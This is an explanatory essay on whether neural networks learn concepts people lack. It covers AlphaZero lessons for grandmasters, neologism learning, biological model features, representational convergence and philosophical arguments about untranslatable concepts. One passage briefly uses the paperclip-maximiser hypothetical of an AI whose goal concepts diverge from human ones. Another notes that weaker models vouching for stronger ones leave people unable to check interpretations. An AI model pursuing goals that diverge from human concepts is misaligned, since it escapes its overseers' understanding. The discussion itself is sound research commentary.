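Schut and colleagues taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title. Each player worked on three or four concepts over three rounds, with four puzzles per concept in each round. The players first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

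| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

The paper prints the last score as 7 out of 15, but its other figures fit a total of 16. Together the players improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, equally well on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the mix of gains and losses across the 13 concepts implies at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than they suggest.

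Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who studied other positions. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player might look harder for surprising moves of any kind. They acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players of this level, who look for such moves anyway.

Their experiment with student networks did include this comparison. Students trained on a concept's positions improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more on random test positions, so they must have learned something general from the concept's positions as well. The grandmasters may also have learned something general from the positions they studied.

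It is also unclear whether the players could have said what they had learned. They never saw a label for any concept, and their comments were mostly about individual moves, which they called "something new" or "not natural". Schut and colleagues wrote the concept descriptions themselves, and they warn that these descriptions may not fully capture the concepts.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking Black to push a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later and still stand better, whereas without the pawn move White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept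 before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Still, Schut and colleagues concede that it is not obvious what the examples have in common.

Chess players already knew the individual ideas, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing a piece, but the way AlphaZero combines and times them seems to be new. Schut and colleagues suspect that people have stronger expectations than AlphaZero about which ideas suit which positions.

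### New words for machine concepts

Chess players have words such as "fork" and "pin" for patterns that would otherwise take a sentence to describe. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need similar words for machine concepts. A new word also makes people less likely to assume that a machine's concept matches their own. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Calling it something like "sentiment-M" would remind people that it may differ from what they mean by sentiment.

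Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word for a concept has an advantage over a long description in existing words, because people can combine words more easily than paragraphs, as when "house" becomes part of "courthouse". They accept that a long enough description might also work, and that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

To create a word that a language model can use, researchers follow three steps:

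1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary, with its own embedding.
2. Collect prompts that contain the token, such as "Give me a ___ answer", each with one answer that shows the concept (y⁺) and one that does not (y⁻).
3. Freeze the rest of the model and adjust only the new embedding until the model favours the first kind of answer.

If p₀ is the probability the original model gives an answer and p is the probability after the change, let r(y) = log p(y) − log p₀(y). Later experiments minimised

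−log σ(β(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))) − log σ(β r(y⁺)),

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and β is a constant. The first term favours y⁺ over y⁻. The second stops the model from achieving this by making both answers less likely. The model behaves exactly as before on any prompt without the new word.

Hewitt and colleagues used the method to learn what kinds of answers Google's model Gemma rates highly. Gemma scored its own answers, and they trained a word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. Asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to give one. The answers it had scored lowest were often refusals, so the word had captured a real pattern in its scoring.

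### Asking a model what a new word means

A model that has learned a word might be able to explain it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small version of Gemma new words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers and flattery. They asked Gemma for synonyms and longer explanations, and had a stronger model condense the explanations into one description. They tested the synonyms and the description by putting each into the prompt in place of the new word. The table shows how far each moved Gemma from its ordinary behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

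| Concept | New word | Long description | Most common synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions usually worked nearly as well as the words, but a description can work without being a good definition. The one for wrong answers was an instruction to write random words, strings of characters and unfinished sentences. It made Gemma's answers more wrong than the training examples, but it did not capture what an incorrect answer is.

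Some explanations work on models but would mislead people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened the answers of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. It passes the test because the test measures a word's effect on a model, not whether a person understands it.

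The researchers had chosen all seven concepts themselves, so they could tell which explanations were odd. They came closer to a machine concept with a word for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the word and 28% of the time with only examples in the prompt. But this experiment tested whether the word could control Gemma, and did not test whether anyone could say what made the answers more probable.

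Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method with the model Mistral 7B in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. For a new word that produced answers suitable for children, the model gave sensible synonyms such as "simple" and "childlike". It also occasionally invented words, including "poornessily", which it explained as making things easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word, which the model had rarely seen in answers, rather than names for concepts of its own.

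### Clues from biological models

Unlabelled features are less surprising in biology, where people have labelled only a small part of what matters. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 a standard database listed only about 350 short functional patterns in proteins, because finding each one takes a lot of laboratory work.

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as other language models learn from text. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applied a sparse autoencoder to a model that predicts how much heat nanobodies, a kind of small antibody, can withstand. Some features corresponded to known sources of stability, such as disulfide bonds. Others pointed to amino acids that nobody had linked to stability before. Finding the known sources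 indirectly supports the method, but the other amino acids are still candidates. Replacing them in the laboratory and measuring how much heat the altered nanobodies withstand would test them directly.

A disease marker reported in January 2026 has had a more direct test. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examined Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente that can detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Earlier work had linked the disease to methylation, a type of chemical mark on DNA. But when Goodfire traced the model's predictions to sparse autoencoder features, nine accounted for most of its success, and all nine tracked fragment length.

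Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths alone, using blood samples from 81 people, and tested it on 25 people from another study. It scored 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers built from methylation or from estimates of which cells the DNA came from scored about 0.55. A classifier that combined all three scored 0.84. The fragment-based approach did not detect Parkinson's disease, which suggests the signal is not common to all brain diseases.

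The score of 0.78 is based on only 25 people, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.56 to 0.95. Goodfire has not shown a biological mechanism, and it cautions that fragment length may reflect how the samples were collected, as some patterns in chest X-rays do. Cancer researchers were already familiar with measuring fragment length, so the model's contribution was a possible new use for it.

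Even a feature with a clear biological label may not work well on every genome. The team that built the DNA model Evo 2 reported a feature for prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested the feature on other genomes and found that it marked prophages cleanly in some but was noisy in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the feature scored 0.636 on average, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations.

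Changing a feature inside a model also shows how the model works, not how cells work. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off features in two models of gene activity and measured the effects on later features. The direction of the effect in the models matched experiments that suppressed genes in real cells only 56.4% of the time. Kendiukhov concludes that the models have learned which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others.

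### Using, sorting and defining

Someone who has learned a concept may perform better at a task that requires it, sort new examples correctly, or be able to define it. A person can do one of these without the others.

The grandmasters did better on the puzzles, but nobody tested whether they could recognize the concept in new positions. Researchers could have mixed positions that involved the concept with others that called for a different kind of surprising move, and asked which ones belonged with the examples. A player who had only become more alert to surprising moves might improve on the puzzles and still fail this test.

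Language models can learn to use a word without learning to tell which examples it describes. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) found that when a word was trained only through requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", models failed tests of recognising and comparing examples in 11 of 12 cases. When the word was trained on questions about examples, they nearly always passed.

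People can also sort examples that they struggle to define. Dutch speakers recognise "gezelligheid", but a translation such as "cosiness" leaves out much of what they mean. Conversely, a chess student can memorise the advice to provoke a weakness before retreating and still not see when it applies. Fragment length is easy to define too, but nobody could diagnose Alzheimer's from the definition alone, and Goodfire's classifier had to combine 11 measurements from particular regions of the genome.

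Sorting examples is the best test of whether people have learned an unfamiliar concept, because it shows where they draw the boundary and doesn't require them to have words for it. The test needs near misses, examples that almost fit the concept, or people may pass by using a simpler property that usually accompanies it. It also needs an answer key, which the direction v could provide for AlphaZero's concepts, since it indicates which plans contain more of the concept. For a chess player who wants to win, playing better matters more than sorting correctly. A definition matters more when people want to teach a concept without the machine, as ophthalmologists can now do with the measured differences between men's and women's retinas.

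## Do separately trained systems arrive at the same concepts?

If the structure of the world favours certain concepts, any capable learner should find them, and people should recognise most of what a network represents. If concepts depend more on a learner's data, senses and goals, more of a network's concepts should be unfamiliar to people. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) argues that this matters in practice because an agent's goals are defined in terms of its own model of the world. For example, a machine that maximises the number of paperclips needs some concept of a paperclip, which may not cover the same objects as the human concept.

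### Reasons to expect the same concepts

Universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits, came out of early research on image classifiers. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah reports that his team found curve detectors in every vision model they had looked at. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews further evidence, including "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. Researchers have also joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, with a simple learned conversion in between, and the combined network still worked well. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones, so curves and edges may be more universal than what the later layers compute.

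The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, offers a reason why learners might agree. Most details of a system affect only what is close to them, and distant parts share just a small summary of information. If X is the full state of one part, Y is the state of a distant part and S(X) is the summary, then

P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | S(X)).

For example, a gas has too many molecules to track, but its temperature and pressure are nearly all that matters to someone across the room.

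Suppose people pass a message down a line, and each person has a 10% chance of reversing a certain yes-or-no detail. The detail's correlation with the original is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, so after 20 people it is about 0.01. A detail that everyone copies exactly arrives intact. A person or machine at the end of the line can learn only from what survives.

Even if this is right, people may not have the concepts yet. Entropy is a useful summary of a gas, but nobody had the concept before the nineteenth century. Some tasks also depend on local details that a summary leaves out, such as the exact arrangement of atoms in a protein. A network trained on such a task would need concepts for those details.

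### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. They expect this because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

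They also show how convergence could happen in an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and one description. Some networks learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. For two events a and b, such a network should learn lists of numbers f(a) and f(b) with

f(a) · f(b) = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + a constant.

If the events occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm of that ratio is ln 8, or about 2.08. This value is the same whether the network is trained on the pictures or the descriptions. That assumes the descriptions preserve all the information in the pictures, but real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues accept that a description may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

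To compare real networks, they used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair i, they found the ten images that a vision model placed closest to the image, N_A(i), and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to the caption, N_B(i). The score is the average overlap,

average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / 10.

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with one another. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16, which means they shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Unrelated models would score about 0.01, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a major difference.

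### Correcting for the size of the models

Some measures of similarity rise with the size of the models even when the models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes, one of which is the length of the activation lists. A common measure, linear CKA, compares two models' full tables of similarities between inputs. For unrelated lists of d random numbers for each of n inputs, its value is roughly r/(1 + r), where r = d/n, which gives 0.5 when d equals n and 0.89 when d is eight times n.

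The other cause is the number of layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model give 288 chances of a lucky match, while a 40-layer model and an 80-layer model give 3,200.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption went with which image and repeating the whole search many times. This gives a threshold τ that unrelated pairings would exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated version of a score s is

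(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes just 0.09.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

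You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, think this is the wrong distinction. The two scores differ in two ways: the nearest-neighbour score covers small regions and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole space and depends on them. To separate these differences, they linked all the inputs for each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then checked which links two models' trees shared. After calibration, more capable models generally shared more links too. When the lengths also had to match, agreement fell, both for the trees and for close neighbours. So as models become more capable, their representations seem to match increasingly in which things are related, but much less in how far apart those things are.

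### Agreement on the broad categories

With only 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million images in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photo of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might now be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

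*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the fall is at least partly due to scale, because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger collection. That is true, but pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score for the image and text models held steady when Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection's size. Vision and language models therefore agree about broad categories but much less about the details within them.

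Longer captions increased agreement between language and vision models only up to 100 to 250 words. Even then, their agreement about the full ordering of similarities between photos was 51% to 58% of the level that vision models reached with one another. Six language models from different families ordered captions within a category almost identically, which suggests the details were not noise. Koepke and colleagues compare the two kinds of model to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a species perceives it. Recent language models also agreed with vision models less than the earlier trend would have predicted from their scores on reasoning tests.

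These similarity scores also can't show what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a pattern activates for dogs and also for foxes on dark nights, it might represent dogs and sometimes activate by mistake, or it might represent "dog or fox in the dark", and the similarity scores would be the same either way.

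### Naming a machine's dimensions

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared people with a neural network on a task both can do, picking the odd one out of three objects. They used 4.7 million human judgments about 1,854 objects. For the image classifier VGG-16, they took the activations just before the final layer and treated the two images whose activations had the largest dot product as the matching pair, which made the third image the odd one out. They recorded 20 million of these choices.

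They then gave every object a list of weights w that predicted these choices. If s_ij = w_i · w_j, the probability that objects i and j form the pair, leaving k out, is

e^(s_ij) / (e^(s_ij) + e^(s_ik) + e^(s_jk)).

Suppose there are two dimensions, "animal" and "green", and the weights are (2, 1) for a frog, (2, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a lettuce. The lettuce is the odd one out 94% of the time. If the weights are instead (1, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 2), which emphasise colour more, the cat is the odd one out just as often. The method allows no negative weights and pushes most weights to zero, because both restrictions tend to make dimensions easier to interpret.

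It produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. Raters who did not know which dimensions came from the network judged whether each was visual, semantic (about an object's meaning, such as being food), a mixture or unclear. They rated six of the network's dimensions unclear (8.57%), compared with five of the human ones (7.35%). By this measure, people could make sense of more than 90% of the network's dimensions. But the unclear dimensions accounted for about twice as much of the variance in the network (8.02%) as in the human data (3.83%).

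But dimensions with similar names often differed. The network's animal dimension was weak for some animals and strong for cages and mesh. The network's dimensions were also more often visual, while the human ones were mostly semantic. Someone who looked only at the names would have overestimated how closely the network's concepts matched human ones.

The study was also likely to find familiar dimensions, because all the objects had everyday names, VGG-16 had learned from categories people chose, and the 70 dimensions left out about 16% of the variation in the network's similarities. Even so, people's own dimensions can be awkward to name. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 from human judgments, including "decay-related or grainy" and "coarse pattern or many things".

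Du and colleagues repeated the odd-one-out task with ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), each model's choices also gave 66 dimensions, most of them easy to interpret and closely aligned with the human ones.

Other studies suggest that a model's agreement with people depends heavily on what it learns from. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that the training data and training task of vision models had a much larger effect on how well they matched human similarity judgments than their size and design, which had almost none. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared human ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models matched people well on properties such as emotion, but less well on the senses and movement. GPT-4,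 which had also learned from images, did better than GPT-3.5.

### Olah's curve

*Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) describes Olah's conjecture about how a model's interpretability changes with its ability. He expects very simple models to be easy to understand and somewhat stronger ones to be harder, because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused approximations. Features should then become clearer until models reach roughly human level. Beyond that, he expects the features to stay crisp but become "quite alien".

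Olah later warned, in a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, that the curve was a vague intuition from around 2017, based on a few image classifiers. He added that the improvement might come from less superposition or less memorising of the training data. In the same discussion, Neel Nanda doubted that the curve fits language models, since one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones.

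Early measurements of language models seemed to support Nanda. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* recounts that when OpenAI automated the labelling of neurons in 2023, the scores fell sharply as the labelled model grew. The labelling methods were weak, however, and in 2026 Cammarata reported that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. His retrained InceptionV1 also became readable without getting larger, so a lack of capacity cannot fully explain why the original was confusing. But Colin and colleagues found no significant link between how well vision models perform and how well people understand their features.

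There is less evidence about the end of the curve where concepts become strange. Language models have no single "human level", because they are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the results on neurons apply to those laboratories' unpublished designs. AlphaZero is a clearer case because it is far stronger than any person at chess. The concepts the grandmasters studied seem to be new combinations of familiar ideas, which makes them less alien than the curve suggests, but Schut and colleagues' filters may have removed the strangest concepts.

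### Machines that agree with each other

Even if separately trained models agreed perfectly with each other, that would not show that they share people's concepts. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that two such models could both learn a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. Adversarial examples come close to a real case, since networks of different designs learned to classify photos using the same faint patterns, which people cannot see.

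tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (2026), argues that the Platonic hypothesis is right and that weaker models can therefore interpret stronger ones. That would help people only if the weaker model could also pass on what it found in words or examples that they can follow.

Models may also agree with people, and with each other, for simpler reasons than the structure of the world. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they would pick up human concepts even if the structure of the world did not favour those concepts. Vision models learn from photos that people chose to take, often with labels that people wrote. Huh and colleagues add that researchers tend to design systems that imitate human reasoning, and that the available hardware favours certain designs.

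The best evidence for natural concepts therefore comes from systems that learn without human descriptions. The modular addition networks learned waves, the nanobody model learned features for disulfide bonds, and AlphaZero's activations contain human chess concepts. In each case, though, the task was narrow, and people had studied it closely enough to recognise what the network learned.

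## Could a network use concepts that no human can grasp?

People recognised the concepts in these networks because they already had them, and the grandmasters could build AlphaZero's plans out of ideas they knew. An ungraspable concept would be a distinction that a network uses and that no human could ever come to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same picture as Hewitt and colleagues, with overlapping sets of machine concepts, C_M, and human concepts, C_H. The machine concepts that people lack are C_M \ C_H. People could acquire some of these through effort, translation or a good explanation. The rest, C_A, would stay out of reach, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call them alien concepts:

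C_A ⊂ C_M \ C_H.

If a machine had tracked entropy in 1800, it would have used a concept that no human had yet (outside C_H) but that humans were able to grasp (not in C_A), since physicists later learned it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe alien concepts both as impossible to understand and as impossible to translate into human terms. Only the first would put a concept beyond human grasp, because people can understand some concepts they cannot translate. Nobody can translate the Dutch word "gezelligheid" exactly, but a foreigner who lives in the Netherlands can learn what it means.

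### Explanatory optimism

If a model's behaviour depended mostly on alien concepts, interpretability research would fail however good its tools became. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore think the field rests on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". The weak version replaces "everything" with "most", so a model could have a few alien concepts as long as its behaviour rarely depended on them. Both versions assume that people have as much time as they need, along with notes, tools and concise explanations.

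Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for the principle, and they leave it to others to define an explanatory complexity class. If the class contains only systems that people can understand, the strong version is true by definition and we learn nothing about language models from it. But if the class contains every network that anyone could train, the principle is a bold claim about the human mind. The word "most" also needs a measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the share of variance explained, which is a poor guide to what matters for a model's answers.

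Their account of understanding as a kind of compression gives some support for optimism. Someone who understands a pendulum can replace a long table of its positions with one equation and a starting point. Random noise has no shorter description, so there is nothing in it to understand. A network that does well on new inputs must have found some regularity, and a regularity allows a shorter description than a list of cases. But people may not be able to follow the shorter description, just as a compressed computer file is much harder to read than the original.

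### Searching for concepts without names

Pierucci and colleagues suspect that models contain many distinctions that researchers have not looked for. They call the distinctions that a model represents and uses its model-native semantic space. Those that people cannot adequately relate to their own concepts are xeno-representations. Entropy would have been one in 1800, so the category includes unfamiliar concepts as well as any that people could never grasp. Finding a xeno-representation therefore would not show that it is beyond human understanding.

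Networks can store information in a huge variety of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts in them, such as refusal, sentiment and location. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why a vast universe shows no sign of other civilisations. They answer that researchers have mostly looked for things they could already name. Probes and network dissection start from concepts that people supply. Researchers who want to find a personality trait in a model start by describing the trait in words. Even with sparse autoencoders, which find features without labels, researchers usually count only the features that people can label afterwards.

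This criticism is fair for most of these methods, but less so for surveys that start from the network's own parts. Cammarata's audits started from neurons, not from a list of concepts, and left few neurons unexplained. Bias can still enter when someone decides that a label is good enough. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A researcher might label it "violated expectation" and stop there, even though the model tracks something more precise that has no name.

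They propose three marks of a candidate xeno-representation:

- researchers can locate it reliably across many contexts;
- changing it affects the model's computation or behaviour;
- attempts to say what it stands for give weak or unstable answers, while the structure itself stays stable.

They recommend looking for candidates in one dataset, testing them on another, and comparing each intervention with a change of the same size in a random direction.

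Parts that contain no strange concept can have the same marks. A neuron that mixes four familiar features could have all three, since its label would vary with the dataset while its behaviour stayed the same. A massive activation could also have all three if researchers tested it only by setting it to zero, a test that Pierucci and colleagues warn is not always a fair comparison. The marks are therefore a reason to study a part more closely. So far there is nothing to apply them to, because all the xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues describe are hypothetical.

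### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a network's possible distinctions outnumber all possible descriptions. They define a property as any set of internal states, such as those in which the refusal direction exceeds a threshold. In the idealised case, activations can take any value, so there are infinitely many states.

A description is a finite string of symbols. We can list all such strings in order, starting with the shortest, so the sets that descriptions pick out also form a list: D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. We can then choose a different state for each place in the list, z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and build a new set S that contains z₁ exactly when D₁ does not, z₂ exactly when D₂ does not, and so on. The table shows the first three steps.

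| Set | Contains z₁? | Contains z₂? | Contains z₃? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | yes | no | yes |
| D₂ | no | no | yes |
| D₃ | yes | yes | yes |
| S | no | yes | no |

S differs from D₁ on whether z₁ is a member, from D₂ on whether z₂ is a member, and so on down the list, so no description picks it out. The rule for building S relies on a complete account of what every string in the language refers to. The language cannot contain that account of itself, so the rule is not a description in that language.

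The proof is sound, but no trained network uses the distinction S. A network is a finite list of weights and a short program for running them. If a neuron separates some states from others, a condition such as "neuron 50 in layer 12 is above 3", together with the weights, specifies exactly which states meet it. Every distinction that the network computes therefore has a finite description.

Real networks also have a finite number of states, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a residual stream has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. It has 2^65,536 possible states, and those states have 2^(2^65,536) possible properties. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits, so there are at most 2^(128 billion) different models of that design, far fewer than the number of possible properties. Even if each of these models used a trillion properties, almost all of the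 possible properties would go unused.

The same argument would apply to a pendulum, whose possible positions also form more sets than anyone could describe. Yet one equation is enough to understand how it swings. So we can tell very little about whether a system is hard to understand from the number of its possible properties.

The finite description also doesn't show that people could grasp every concept a network uses. A file of 128 billion bits describes what the network does without making it understandable to anyone. Pierucci and colleagues accept that counting cannot show whether trained models use xeno-representations, and they leave that question to experiments.

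### Davidson's objection to untranslatable schemes

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that nobody could have grounds for saying that someone else thinks in completely different concepts. He was arguing against claims about human cultures and scientific revolutions, such as Thomas Kuhn's remark that scientists in different traditions "live in different worlds". Davidson notes that Kuhn describes the older worlds very well in modern language.

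Davidson treats languages that we can translate into one another as sharing a conceptual scheme, so a completely different scheme would belong to a language we could not translate at all. But to treat someone's noises as speech, we have to credit the speaker with detailed beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how we could do that without translating some of what they say. If we could translate none of it, we would have little reason to think it was a language.

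Someone might reply that a scheme could be largely true and still untranslatable. Davidson answers that we have no grip on truth in a language apart from translation. He relies on a test from the logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of truth for German, written in English, should produce sentences such as

"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The second half of the sentence is a translation of the first, so we could not write the second half for a language we cannot translate.

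Davidson also imagines that we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian ourselves. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating, and not doing something else. The same doubt applies to the proposal that weaker AI models could interpret stronger ones for people. If people cannot check any of the results, their only evidence that the interpretations are correct is the weaker model's own output.

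This argument is much weaker against a single strange feature than against a wholly alien mind. Davidson accepts that one language may have a predicate with no equivalent in another, and that we can make sense of such a gap when we can translate most of what surrounds it. Language models learn from human text and share a great many concepts with people, so an unnamed feature would be surrounded by many familiar concepts.

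Researchers can also use causal interventions to show that a network uses a feature before anyone has translated it, and an interpreter of speech lacks this kind of evidence. Davidson argues that we could never be in a position to judge that others have radically different concepts, but he adds that it would be equally wrong to announce that everyone shares one conceptual scheme.

### Content that people cannot translate

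In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) give two replies to Davidson. First, we might recognise that an AI system is sorting objects into categories and still find that none of our categories matches. Second, Davidson's method of translation works by attributing beliefs and desires, which an AI system may not have.

They imagine a community in which people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else, and identifies a single crucial factor. It finds this factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody had named. Or it might cut across "disease", "weather" and every other category we use, so that people would struggle to say what kind of thing it was.

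Cappelen and Dever think people might learn such a category from examples. They would at least know that the system was sorting things by whether they have the factor, much as a human word like "poisonous" does. If no number of examples showed where the boundary lay, people could still look for a human concept that came close. This would be harder with a system that did not sort things at all. Cappelen and Dever describe an AI that draws maps and keeps changing its own methods, until its maps mix space, time and politics and nobody recognises them as maps.

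People could also invent a word, such as "gloobish", to mean "has whatever the system detects when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever point out that this is easy but achieves very little, since the definition only refers to the machine. They want "gloobish" to mean the property itself. People sometimes manage this by relying on experts. A patient can use the name of a disease correctly without being able to diagnose it, because doctors can. It is unclear whether relying on a machine would work the same way, since it may not know anything in the sense that a doctor does. Inventing a word for a feature is therefore not evidence that anyone has grasped it.

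Even when a concept has no translation, people may be able to find a useful substitute. "Ouch" does not mean the same thing as "I am in pain", because it expresses pain rather than reporting it, but someone who heard every "ouch" as a report would understand most of what mattered. Similarly, a description of a painting captures part of what the painting shows.

Cappelen and Dever add that an AI system might get its content in an unfamiliar way. Philosophers disagree about what gives human words their meaning, but the usual candidates are speakers' intentions, shared conventions and the history of a word's use. Perhaps none of these applies inside a network. In their earlier book *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever imagine a loan applicant who points to a number, 13,483, produced by one neuron in a credit-scoring network, and asks what it means. The bank replies that the number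 means nothing by itself and that only the network as a whole assesses her.

There must be some limit on what could give such a number meaning. Otherwise, as Cappelen and Dever note, someone could claim that a pet rock says that it is snowing because of where its quartz crystals lie. In their comparison, a society without banks could have a recession, because barter can slow down, but nobody could define its recessions as times when everyone needs a haircut, since haircuts have nothing to do with economic activity. Similarly, the rock's crystals do nothing that content does. A feature that passes the working test of content has a much stronger claim to meaning than the rock, even if nobody can translate it.

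### Arguments for limits on human thought

These replies leave open whether any concept is beyond people altogether. Several philosophers have argued that some truths must be, because the human mind is a product of evolution with a particular structure. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, sets out the argument of the philosopher Jerry Fodor in roughly these steps:

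1. Human minds have a built-in structure.
2. A mind with a built-in structure cannot entertain every possible belief.
3. Therefore, some significant truths about the world are unthinkable for people.

The linguist Noam Chomsky makes a similar argument. He distinguishes problems, which people could solve in principle, from mysteries, which they could not. He thinks an innate capacity for science limits the theories people can form, much as an innate capacity for language limits the grammars children can learn.

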